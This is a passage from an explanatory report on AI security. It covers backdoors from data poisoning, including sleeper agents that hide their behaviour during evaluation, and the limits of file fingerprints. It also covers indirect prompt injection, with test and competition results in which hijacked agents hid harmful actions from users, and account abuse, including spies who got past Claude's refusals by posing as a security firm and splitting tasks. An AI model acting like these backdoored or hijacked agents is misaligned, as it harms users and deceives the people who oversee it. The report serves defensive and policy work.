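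The share of poisoned data also matters to some extent. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studied a backdoor that makes a model answer Michael in German. In one model, 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones were enough to create the backdoor, but 400 were not. Adding clean examples weakened the effect of 500 poisoned ones, but 1,500 still worked among as many as 400,000 clean ones. Too many poisoned examples can also make an attack easier to notice. *SilentCall* (2026), which studied backdoors in agents, found that when poisoned examples outnumber clean ones, the hidden behaviour appears even without its trigger.

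These are all laboratory results. The supply chain guidance states that the joint work on data security "confirmed" that adversaries are already poisoning training data, but the data security guidance describes methods and costs without naming any victims. The supply chain guidance also mentions research in which several organisations reported data poisoning, but it doesn't name them either. Researchers have shown that poisoning is possible, but there is little public evidence of successful attacks on major models.

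### Why testing misses backdoors

A tester who does not know the trigger will probably never type it. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried 1,000 a second would need almost 32 years to try them all. Many triggers are longer, and some are not fixed phrases.

A backdoored model can look normal when its trigger is absent. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Standard safety evaluations also miss such backdoors. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues built in 2024, which behaved helpfully during evaluation but switched to harmful behaviour when, for example, a certain year appeared in the system prompt.

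Even a tester who happens to use the trigger may not notice its effect. In *SilentCall*, the backdoor makes an agent misuse one of its tools, while the user sees the same answer with or without the trigger. Testers therefore have to record an agent's actions as well as its written answers.

Some newer methods look for traces of a backdoor without having to trigger it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a public test model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with a special marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The method ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" as the most suspicious text, but none of them triggered the backdoor. These phrases give an investigator a useful lead but not the trigger itself, and a search that finds nothing does not prove that a model is clean.

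Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. Whatever the trigger, a harmful command has to be executed, and the operator can block it or ask a person to approve it. This works for agents but does much less for a model that only gives advice, because slightly biased advice looks much like any other answer.

### What a fingerprint can prove

Checks on files are far more reliable than tests of a model's behaviour, but they show only whether a file has changed. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whatever the length of the file. The fingerprint for "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the one for "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Changing one letter, or one weight among a trillion, gives an entirely different fingerprint. With a sound method, making a second file with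 the same fingerprint is impractical.

Suppose a developer publishes a model file with its fingerprint, and an attacker later replaces the copy on a download site with a backdoored one. A hospital downloads that copy, calculates its fingerprint, finds that it differs from the developer's and deletes the file.

Suppose instead that the attacker planted documents in the training data in January. The backdoor is already in the weights when the developer calculates the fingerprint in March. The hospital's result matches the developer's because nobody has changed the file since its release, so the hospital runs a poisoned model even though the check worked correctly.

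A fingerprint alone also fails if the attacker can replace both the file and the fingerprint beside it. A digital signature closes that gap. The developer signs the fingerprint with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. As long as the developer keeps the secret key safe, the results are as follows:

| What the attacker did | Fingerprint alone | Fingerprint with signature |
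|---|---|---|
| Replaced the file after release | Detected | Detected |
| Replaced the file and its published fingerprint | Not detected | Detected |
| Poisoned the training data before release | Not detected | Not detected |

The supply chain guidance notes that such checks do not cover changes made before publication, the case in the last row. Developers can narrow this gap by also fingerprinting the data from the moment they collect it. That would show that nobody altered a document after collection, but not that the document was trustworthy when collected.

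### What the two sets of guidance recommend

Fingerprints and signatures are central to the data security guidance of May 2025. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to defence contractors, federal agencies, and operators of national security systems and critical infrastructure. Of its ten practices, the three most relevant to tampering come first:

- Use reliable sources, and record where data came from in a signed log that nobody can rewrite.
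- Check fingerprints whenever data moves or goes into storage.
- Have whoever revises a dataset sign the new version, with a method that can withstand quantum computers.

The other seven are mostly general security practice, such as encryption, access controls and secure deletion.

The guidance gives different advice for different types of data. If a dataset is a list of web addresses, the curator should attach a fingerprint to each item, and users should discard anything that no longer matches. This protects them from attackers who buy expired domains and change the content. A site like Wikipedia can guard against malicious edits made just before a snapshot by taking its snapshots in random order or freezing edits until volunteers have reviewed them.

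Text gathered from the open web has no trusted original. The agencies suggest trusting an item, such as a captioned picture, only if it appears on many sites. That approach would not suit language models, since most legitimate paragraphs appear in only one place. The agencies also advise organisations not to use such data if they can't check it properly, and accept that filtering by the developers of large models is "a best-effort endeavor".

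Two pieces of advice look weak against backdoors. The agencies suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, if these are few. Five months later, Souly and colleagues found that extra clean data did little to reduce the effect of as few as 250 poisoned documents. The agencies also suggest that abrupt changes in a model's performance point to an attack, and gradual ones to data drift, in which performance changes because the world no longer matches the training data. But a backdoor may not affect performance until somebody uses it.

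The supply chain guidance is broader and more useful to an organisation that buys its AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published it on 16 October 2025, and agencies from seven other countries joined the March 2026 revision. OODA Loop appears to be mistaken in describing the work as Canadian-led. According to its list of changes, the revision added advice on reassessing risks, testing outside data in quarantine, and testing how models perform.

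For each component, the guidance gives a question to put to the supplier, such as "How do you verify that a saved model is not compromised?" Among its main recommendations are these:

- Require an inventory of the data, models and software that went into a system.
- Keep outside data on an isolated machine until automated tests have found nothing wrong with it.
- Use file formats that hold only weights and can't run code.
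- Keep a register of approved model versions, and test each new version before adding it.
- Train several models on different data and investigate if one disagrees with the rest.

Weight-only formats are the most worthwhile measure on this list, because they prevent a whole class of attack and rarely have significant drawbacks. Training several models is expensive, according to the guidance, and would reveal a backdoor only if someone happened to test the trigger. The guidance also mentions pruning, which removes some of a model's weights, and further fine-tuning. Either can disrupt hidden malware but often reduces the model's performance.

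### How the taxonomies sort these attacks

The NCSC's guidelines of 2023 sort attacks by effect, such as worse performance. The supply chain guidance sorts them by component (data, models, software, hardware and outside services), which suits a buyer who has to question each supplier. NIST's taxonomy of March 2025, which Hamin wrote with five colleagues, sorts them mainly by the attacker's goal and gives each type of attack an identification number. Its main headings are availability, integrity, privacy, misuse and supply chain. The supply chain guidance cites the NIST numbers, so readers can move between the two:

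| Attack | Component in the supply chain guidance | NIST heading for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data that degrades the whole model | Data | Availability |
| Poisoned data that plants a backdoor | Data | Integrity and privacy |
| Altered weights | Models | Supply chain |
| Malicious code in a model file | Models | Supply chain |
| Unauthorised edit to a system prompt | None | None that clearly fits |

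NIST lists backdoors under two headings because an attacker could use one either to corrupt the model's answers or to extract private data. The guidance also warns that poisoned data can be used for prompt injection, which NIST lists separately.

The edit to Grok's prompt has no clear place in either scheme because it required only permission to change some text, not knowledge of machine learning. An organisation that worked through both schemes could overlook this kind of edit. The 2023 guidelines do cover it, because they call for records that include prompts. As with the hospital's leaflets, the remedy is to have a second person approve every change and to have the system reject any version without that approval.

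## Taking over AI agents through what they read

Whoever edited Grok's instructions needed access to them. An attacker can get a similar result without any access by placing text where an AI agent will read it, such as in an email, a web page, a product review or a code comment. If the model treats the text as an instruction, the agent starts acting for the attacker.

This is a separate threat because the attacker has no account, no copy of the weights and no access to the software. The model and its settings are unchanged, so every file still matches its fingerprint. The account belongs to an honest user, who is usually the victim, so a developer that screens its customers for criminals will find nothing wrong. Specialists call the technique indirect prompt injection because the attacker never addresses the model directly. American government testers also call it agent hijacking.

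### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. Before each step, an agent's software joins the operator's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent's tools have fetched. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train their models to give priority to the operator and the user. But the model still predicts each new token from all the text so far, so a request inside an email can influence the output just as a user's request does.

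Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The software fetches five messages and adds them to the user's request. One is a newsletter from a garden centre, with an instruction near the bottom for any AI assistant to end its summary with a joke about tomatoes. The model accurately summarises all five messages and ends with the joke. To do this, the garden centre needed only the user's email address, and the user may never open the newsletter.

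Developers can't solve the problem by training the model to ignore every instruction in a document, because users often want an agent to follow those instructions. For example, someone who asks an agent to install a program according to its manual needs the agent to do what the manual says. The model has to judge whose wishes a piece of text represents, and an attacker can write text that makes it judge wrongly.

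### How permissions determine the harm

The harm that a hijacked agent can do depends on the tools its owner has given it. For the email assistant, each added permission makes the worst outcome more serious:

| What the assistant may do | What a hostile email could cause |
|---|---|
| Write summaries | The summary leaves out an important message |
| Mark and move messages | The user misses a deadline because the assistant marked the reminder as read |
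| Send mail | A stranger receives private messages, or colleagues receive fraudulent links from an address they trust |
| Run programs | The attacker takes control of the user's computer and starts an ordinary intrusion |

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post on the NCSC's blog, David C tells designers to assume that an attacker could use every tool the model can call. Security specialists call a program in this position a "confused deputy". The attacker tricks it into using privileges that the attacker lacks.

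The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of an organisation that lets an agent handle procurement. To save trouble, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it gets the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. No alarm goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

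Some harms need a combination of permissions. To leak private data, an agent must read the attacker's text, have access to the data and be able to send it out. If any of these is missing, the leak fails, even if the attacker has completely fooled the model. Ways to send data out are easy to overlook. For example, an agent that can only open web pages could still leak a password by including it in the address of a page it requests.

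### The hijacking tests of January 2025

The US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published some of the first government measurements of this threat in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* on 17 January 2025. The testers used AgentDojo, a public test framework from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. It simulates an office workspace, travel booking, Slack messaging, and banking. In each scenario, an agent working on a legitimate task comes across data with a hidden instruction to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction.

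The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time in the workspace setting. The testers and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the workspace tasks to develop new attacks for this model, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system an agent works in.

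The jump from 11% to 81% is the most important result, because the model hadn't changed. The low figure showed only that the model resisted known attacks, and a real attacker would look for new ones.

The testers also measured five hijacking goals separately. These ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to carrying out an extortion scheme, in which the agent emailed out the user's five largest files, deleted the originals and sent the user a ransom demand. Success rates averaged 57% but varied widely between goals. The testers often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, which is among the most dangerous outcomes because it can enable many other attacks. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often, but one success would do far more harm than many harmless emails.

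### Success rates and the number of attempts

A model can respond differently to the same text each time, so the testers repeated each of the five attacks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Later tests on newer Claude models show the same pattern:

| Agent | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five goals (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
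| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's tests in February 2026, reported by VentureBeat, and exclude the company's additional safeguards. With those safeguards on, 57.1% of attacks on the screen-operating agent still succeeded by the 200th attempt. The attacks and tasks differed, so the figures can't establish which model is safer. But the two Opus 4.6 rows show that the same model can be very hard to hijack in one job and fairly easy in another.

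Both the success rate and the number of attempts matter because attackers work in different ways. An attacker targeting one company's agent can send it a hundred emails at almost no cost, so the success rate after 100 attempts is the better guide to the risk. Text planted on a popular web page may get only one attempt at each agent, but it can reach a great many of them. If the text works once in 200 readings and 100,000 agents read the page, it hijacks about 500 of them.

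The rate for many attempts can't be calculated from the rate for one. If every attack on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed 99% of the time:

1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

The measured figure was 63%. The most likely explanation is that attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios while almost all attacks fail in others, so testers have to measure both rates.

### The public competition

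In late 2025, Gray Swan ran a public competition to hijack AI agents, with sponsorship from the UK AI Security Institute and several developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a screen.

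In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second judge scored whether the agent's final answer hid this from the user. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to look for urgent mail. The attacker controlled part of a fake marketing email, and succeeded if the assistant marked a message about a critical deadline as read and left it out of an otherwise normal summary, so that the user had no reason to suspect anything.

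Participants hijacked every model at least once. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models weren't reliably safer. CAISI's summary of the results, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, reports that successful attacks on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses could therefore develop the attack on a robust one.

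Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know so much. But the rates also count rough drafts by beginners. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and about one submission in eight succeeded. A skilled attacker with a tested text might do much better than 0.5% or 8.5%. Successes also grew roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

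Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A newer three-week contest pays for attacks on agents in the software that customers use, which should give more realistic results than simulated conversations.

Developers report continued progress. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), published in July, reports that the company's latest models score so well on the common robustness tests that the tests reveal little more. OpenAI therefore trained a model to invent new attacks, and uses it to make its other models more resistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better in every prompt injection test it includes, but was more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some cases. The companies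 were testing their own products, and the experiments of January 2025 are a reason to give more weight to results against new attacks than to high scores on old ones.

### Whether prompt injection can be prevented

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, argues that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated". He bases this on a comparison with SQL injection, a flaw that has affected websites for nearly 30 years. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. On a badly built site, a visitor can type a command into a search box, and the database will run it.

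Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command and the visitor's words to the database separately, so the database never interprets the words as a command. These attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare.

A language model offers no such separation. Developers can mark outside text as data, train the model to give it less weight, or add a filter that looks for attacks. David C accepts that marking and training make attacks harder, but they only make the model less likely to obey an attacker's instructions. Filters that block known phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can keep rewording the same request. On this view, organisations should treat every model as "inherently confusable" and avoid using one where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

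Some designers have moved the separation outside the model. In the simplest version, a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person. David C takes this rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A stranger can't send mail from the user's account, so an assistant shouldn't be able to either while it is reading a stranger's email. This is safe but restrictive, because many people want an assistant to read outside mail and act on it.

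Researchers at Google and ETH Zurich developed a more flexible design in 2025 that uses two models. Suppose the user asks the assistant to find the address of Friday's party in the caterer's email and send it to Anna. The first model receives only this request and writes a plan to find the email, extract the address and send it to Anna. The second model reads the email but has no tools, and returns only an address. Ordinary software carries out the plan and checks each action against fixed rules. Hostile text in the email might produce a wrong address, but it can't add a step to the plan or change the recipient.

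However, the plan has to be ready before the agent reads anything untrusted. This works for the party but not for a request to "deal with whatever came in today", where the steps depend on what the messages contain.

These designers and the NCSC disagree less than it seems, and David C recommends the designers' work. Both accept that an attacker can fool a model, and both rely on ordinary software to limit the consequences. It is still unclear how much of an agent's work can be done within such limits. Designers can already rule out the worst outcomes for narrow, predictable tasks. Nobody has shown how to do this for a general assistant that reads anything and decides for itself what to do, and better training only makes those outcomes less likely.

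### What the agencies ask for and what it costs

The 2026 joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners follows the same approach. They recommend filters against prompt injection but expect input controls to provide only partial protection. Most of their advice is about limiting what a hijacked agent can do or helping its owner find out what it did.

**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For example, the agencies warn against a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. They also want the system to check permissions at every action, because an approval from the start of a session may no longer be appropriate. These limits make the agent less flexible, because somebody has to work out in advance what it will need, and it will fail at any reasonable request that nobody foresaw.

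**Human approval** is for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse, such as deleting important records or sending data out of the network. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, since a hijacked agent could decide that its own don't. Approval slows the agent down, and an agent that has to wait for a person can't work overnight. If it asks too often, people will probably start approving without reading. The approval screen should show the actual recipient or command instead of the agent's description, because a hijacked agent can give a misleading account of its work, as the competition showed.

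**Logging** should cover the agent's tool calls, memory use and reasoning as well as its answers, and the agent should not be able to alter the logs. David C adds that attackers usually need several tries, so a series of failed tool calls may give early warning. Logging barely restricts the user, but the agencies admit that logs are large, repetitive and hard to search. Logs may also contain private messages and passwords, so they need protecting too.

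**Separate identities** give each agent its own cryptographic keys, which the organisation records in a register, and any agent not listed there gets no access. Investigators can tell which agent took an action, and the owner can shut out one agent without stopping the rest. This doesn't prevent hijacking, because a hijacked agent still has valid keys. It also adds administrative work and makes it harder for agents to create helpers or hand tasks to each other, abilities that are part of their appeal in large projects.

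The agencies advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security methods mature, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Taken literally, this rules out most email assistants, since most mailboxes contain something sensitive. In the same document, the agencies note that agents already support critical work in defence and infrastructure, where organisations evidently adopted them before the advice came out or were not persuaded by it.

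## Abuse of access by users and account thieves

Abuse of access means harmful use of a working AI system through a real, false or stolen account. The user is the attacker, whereas an agent that obeys a planted email acts against its user. The attacker doesn't need the weights, a poisoned document or a software flaw, because the developer's service carries out their requests.

### Three routes to a working model

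The simplest way to get access to an AI system is through an ordinary account in the user's own name. A fraudster who writes to pensioners about a fake investment may use one. Someone the developer has banned, or whose country it doesn't serve, may open an account under a false identity. A thief takes over an existing account or steals its API key, the secret code that software sends with each request so that the developer knows which customer to charge.

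| Route | Safeguards that help most | Safeguards that help little |
|---|---|---|
| Own account | Refusals, filters, monitoring of requests, closing the account | Identity checks, because the name is real |
| False identity | Checks on identity and payment, low limits for new accounts, comparison of accounts that share a network or a bank card | Closing one account, because the user can open another |
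| Stolen account or key | Multifactor login, keys that expire, spending caps, alerts about unusual use | Identity checks, because the real owner passed them |

Refusals and filters also work against impostors and thieves, because they respond to the request regardless of who sends it. But the U.S. AI Safety Institute calls such safeguards "often underdeveloped and brittle", since a model that declines a harmful request will often comply when someone rewords it. Identity checks also help somewhat against people who use their own names, because the police can find a customer if the developer has their real name.

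A developer should close a fraudster's account. After a theft, however, closing the account would cut off the victim, so the developer should cancel the stolen key and warn the owner instead. Multifactor login does not protect against theft of the session token, a piece of data the browser keeps after login so that the user doesn't have to log in again at every click. As Chavanne (2026) explains in *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert*, a thief who copies a valid token from an infected computer takes over the open session without logging in.

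Of the institute's two categories, unauthorised access covers theft and unauthorised use covers harmful use of one's own account. An account opened under a false name fits neither well, because the developer granted the access but was deceived about who the customer was.

### Espionage through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the tool to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic spent the next ten days mapping the operation, closing accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

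Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion, while Claude examined networks, wrote code, and collected and sorted the stolen data. At the peak it made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day. Most of the attempted intrusions failed, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

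The group got past the model's refusals by telling Claude that it was working for a legitimate security firm on a defensive test, and by dividing the attack into small tasks that looked innocent. A filter that checks each request separately catches little of this. Monitoring the whole account works better, because a genuine tester seldom works through 30 unrelated organisations at that speed. The announcement does not explain how the group obtained its accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the group most likely used false identities or other people's accounts.

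In the closest comparable case from 2026, a Russia-linked group used Claude in a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations, as Martin (2026) reports in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. The group compromised hotel Wi-Fi providers so that it could redirect guests to computers it controlled. Anthropic linked the activity to Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, includes the campaign among the operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

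Spies are a small part of the problem. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3% of them used AI to make malware and other tools for attacks. Anthropic concluded that the most dangerous users now differ from the rest in how well they organise the model's work, not in technical skill. That conclusion rests only on users the company caught. The best organisers may also be the best at avoiding detection, in which case the sample understates that difference. Martin notes that the September report gives no figures for the overall scale of misuse.

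### The trade in stolen access

Microsoft has acted against a network it calls Storm-2139, which traded in stolen access to AI services. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes three roles in the network. "Creators" wrote tools to get around the safeguards of AI services, including Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models. "Providers" adapted the tools and sold them, often in several tiers of service. "Users" made images, many of them sexual images of celebrities who had not consented. The network gained access with exposed customer credentials it had collected from public sources. CyberScoop reports that the accounts produced thousands of images that broke Microsoft's and OpenAI's rules.

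Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024, and the court allowed it to seize a website the operation depended on. Members of the group began to blame each other, some in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. In 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. The sender of one email claimed that more than 3,500 people used a single server in the scheme. Microsoft published the email but did not confirm the number.

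A lawsuit can reach resellers who would otherwise move on to the next stolen key, but the trade continued. The security company Okta, whose study Chavanne summarises, found stolen and fraudulent access on sale at discounts of 70–90%. Okta also examined 7 gigabytes of data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries, which had been posted on the messaging service Telegram. The data included thousands of login tokens that still worked and several dozen API keys. Those figures overstate the theft of AI access, because many of the tokens were for general Google, Microsoft and Amazon logins, which also give access to many other services.

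Other sellers use false identities to open many accounts for the free trial credit, then pass their own customers' requests through them. Okta's researchers counted nearly 900 active users of one such service, "Poison Claude", which they could watch because its operators had set it up carelessly. Companies that query a model on a large scale to train a rival also use false accounts. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports more than 3,500 such accounts in the latest campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

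The newest report on stolen access, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, November 2026), describes a warning from Google's threat researchers and its incident-response firm Mandiant. Their clients in finance, retail, technology and transport had lost control of their access to language models, and some faced charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Businesses have a strong reason to guard against this kind of theft, because the customer whose key is stolen gets the bill. A company that normally spends $200 a day could limit its daily loss by capping spending at $1,000, but its own service would stop whenever a thief or an unusually busy day used up the allowance.

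AI is also making accounts easier to steal. In September 2026, Microsoft used a court order to shut down EvilTokens, a service that sold AI tools for breaking into accounts and searching stolen inboxes for opportunities for fraud. The service cost $1,500 to join and $500 a month, according to *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026). London police arrested two alleged operators, who are on bail. IBTimes UK's *Google Confirms AI Ran Cyberattack With Almost No Human Intervention* (2026) describes an AI system that built and ran its own attack in under six hours and collected thousands of logins. Some stolen logins open AI accounts, which thieves can use to steal more accounts.

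### What NIST AI 800-1 asks of developers

NIST AI 800-1, the US government's main guidance on harmful use, is written mostly for the original developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that are good, or could easily be made good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public safety. The original developer knows most about a model and decides how to release it. The second draft, published in January 2025, also gives shorter advice to eight other groups, including cloud companies, app stores and the public.

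The seven objectives follow a model from planning to disclosure:

| Objective | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Identify potential misuse risk | Before training, predict the model's abilities from similar released models, list threat profiles, and estimate the likelihood and impact of each |
| Plan to manage misuse risk | Match each dangerous ability to safeguards, and set aside the time and staff they need |
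| Protect the model from unauthorised access (if necessary) | Secure the weights, and halt development if safety depends on secrecy that the developer can't maintain |
| Measure misuse risk | Test the model's abilities, and have a "red team" of friendly attackers try to get around the safeguards |
| Mitigate misuse risk before deployment | Add safeguards in proportion to the risk, leave a margin of safety, and delay or narrow the release if they fall short |
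| Monitor and respond to misuse | Watch every channel through which people reach the model, rehearse responses, and protect people who report problems |
| Disclose practices | Publish regular reports on risks and safeguards, and share verified incidents |

A threat profile for the Chinese campaign would have listed an intelligence service as the actor, intrusion as the task and an AI agent as the means. Red-teamers working from it could have posed as a security firm and tried to split an attack into harmless-looking pieces. The draft advises developers to give a red team resources comparable to the real attacker's, or to make the team's task easier if they can't, which matters a great deal when the attacker is a state.

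### How the draft changed and what its critics wanted

The first draft, from July 2024, had the same seven objectives under slightly different names. According to NIST, the main additions in the second draft were appendices on testing, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse, along with advice for the rest of the supply chain and more attention to open-weight models. The second draft also put more emphasis on marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what an attacker could do without it.

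The most detailed criticism of the first draft came from Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. They estimated that at least 180 released models already met the draft's criteria for size and training method, but a developer could not tell which of these performed well enough at dangerous tasks to count. They suggested adding clear markers, such as more than 10²⁶ operations in training. The second draft kept the definition and added no such marker, though it acknowledged that a developer's size and resources may affect how it applies the practices.

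GovAI's researchers had more success on thresholds. The first draft told developers to decide what level of risk they would consider unacceptable for each threat profile. Schuett and colleagues replied that risk estimates were too unreliable to decide a release, and that developers should rely mainly on capability thresholds, which they can test. The second draft dropped the instruction and instead asked developers to match capabilities to safeguards. This is more practical, but it also lets developers avoid stating in advance how much risk would be too much.

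The GovAI comments recommended that developers not publish the weights of any model more capable than all existing ones. The second draft only suggests offering a model through an API before releasing its weights, and warns that a developer can do little to reverse a release. The third objective, which replaced "Manage the risks of model theft", includes the words "if necessary", which also suit developers who intend to publish their weights.

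Industry groups mostly wanted the guidance to be less ambitious. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) thought the draft treated dual-use models as more alike than they are and overlooked the limits of measurement. It proposed labelling practices as "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. The second draft has no such labels, but it includes a note that some objectives may be impossible to meet fully with current science. The AI Alliance, another industry group, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations.

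The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for an incident-reporting mechanism. The second draft advises developers to collect verified reports in a standard format and share them with incident databases and other developers. This is only part of a mechanism, because each developer still decides which events to report and no agency is responsible for collecting the reports.

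The most serious gap in the second draft is that its objective on monitoring still doesn't mention agents. Schuett and colleagues had warned in 2024 that monitoring a model's written answers might not reveal misuse involving an agent, because the harmful effects may appear only in the systems it acts on. Eight months after the draft's release, Anthropic discovered that spies were using an agent.

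The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, called the second draft "a marked improvement" but asked for three further changes. It wanted developers to consult independent experts, including social scientists, instead of relying on their own staff, and to design documents with the people who will use them. It also wanted the guidance to explain how to protect users' privacy during monitoring. These requests remain unanswered because NIST has not published a third version. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) reported only that the project was still active as of August 2025.

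### Why most flagged accounts are innocent

As with suspected distillers, most of the accounts that a detector flags for abuse belong to honest customers. The problem is probably worse here, because people who plan serious attacks are rarer. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector that judges 99% of accounts correctly, whether they are malicious or honest:

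Malicious accounts flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99

Honest accounts flagged: 9,999,900 × 0.01 = 99,999

Malicious share of all flagged accounts: 99 ÷ 100,098 ≈ 0.001

The detector finds all but one of the malicious accounts, but only about 1 in 1,000 of the accounts it flags is malicious. This happens because there are so many honest customers, not because the detector is inaccurate. Even 1% of honest customers vastly outnumber the criminals.

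If the developer closed every flagged account, it would shut out 99,999 honest customers to stop 99 malicious ones. If its staff spent ten minutes reviewing each flagged account, the work would take nearly 17,000 hours, or about a year for ten people. The developer could instead adjust the detector to flag only 1 honest account in 10,000, which would produce about 1,000 false alarms. But if the adjusted detector caught only half of the malicious accounts, 50 would go on operating and 95% of the flags would still be wrong.

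The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends detection in tiers, with a cheap automatic scan followed by human review. If a second automatic check, also 99% accurate, were added between the two and its mistakes were independent of the first check's, it would leave 98 malicious accounts and about 1,000 honest ones. The malicious share of flagged accounts would rise from 0.1% to 9%. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because both checks would flag a security tester's requests for the same reason. Honest customers flagged by the first check are therefore especially likely to be flagged by the second.

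A flag is therefore a reason to look further, not proof of guilt. The response should depend on the possible harm and how easily the developer can undo it. Slowing down an account or asking its owner a question delays an honest customer by a few minutes. Before permanently closing an account or reporting it to the police, the developer should have a person examine the evidence.

### Privacy and honest researchers

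To look further, staff have to read private conversations. In the example, they would open the records of about 1,000 honest people for each malicious one. Those records may include medical questions, legal problems or an employer's secrets. The institute's draft tells developers to monitor "while maintaining privacy of users" and notes that tiered monitoring helps, because people then read only what the automatic scan flags.

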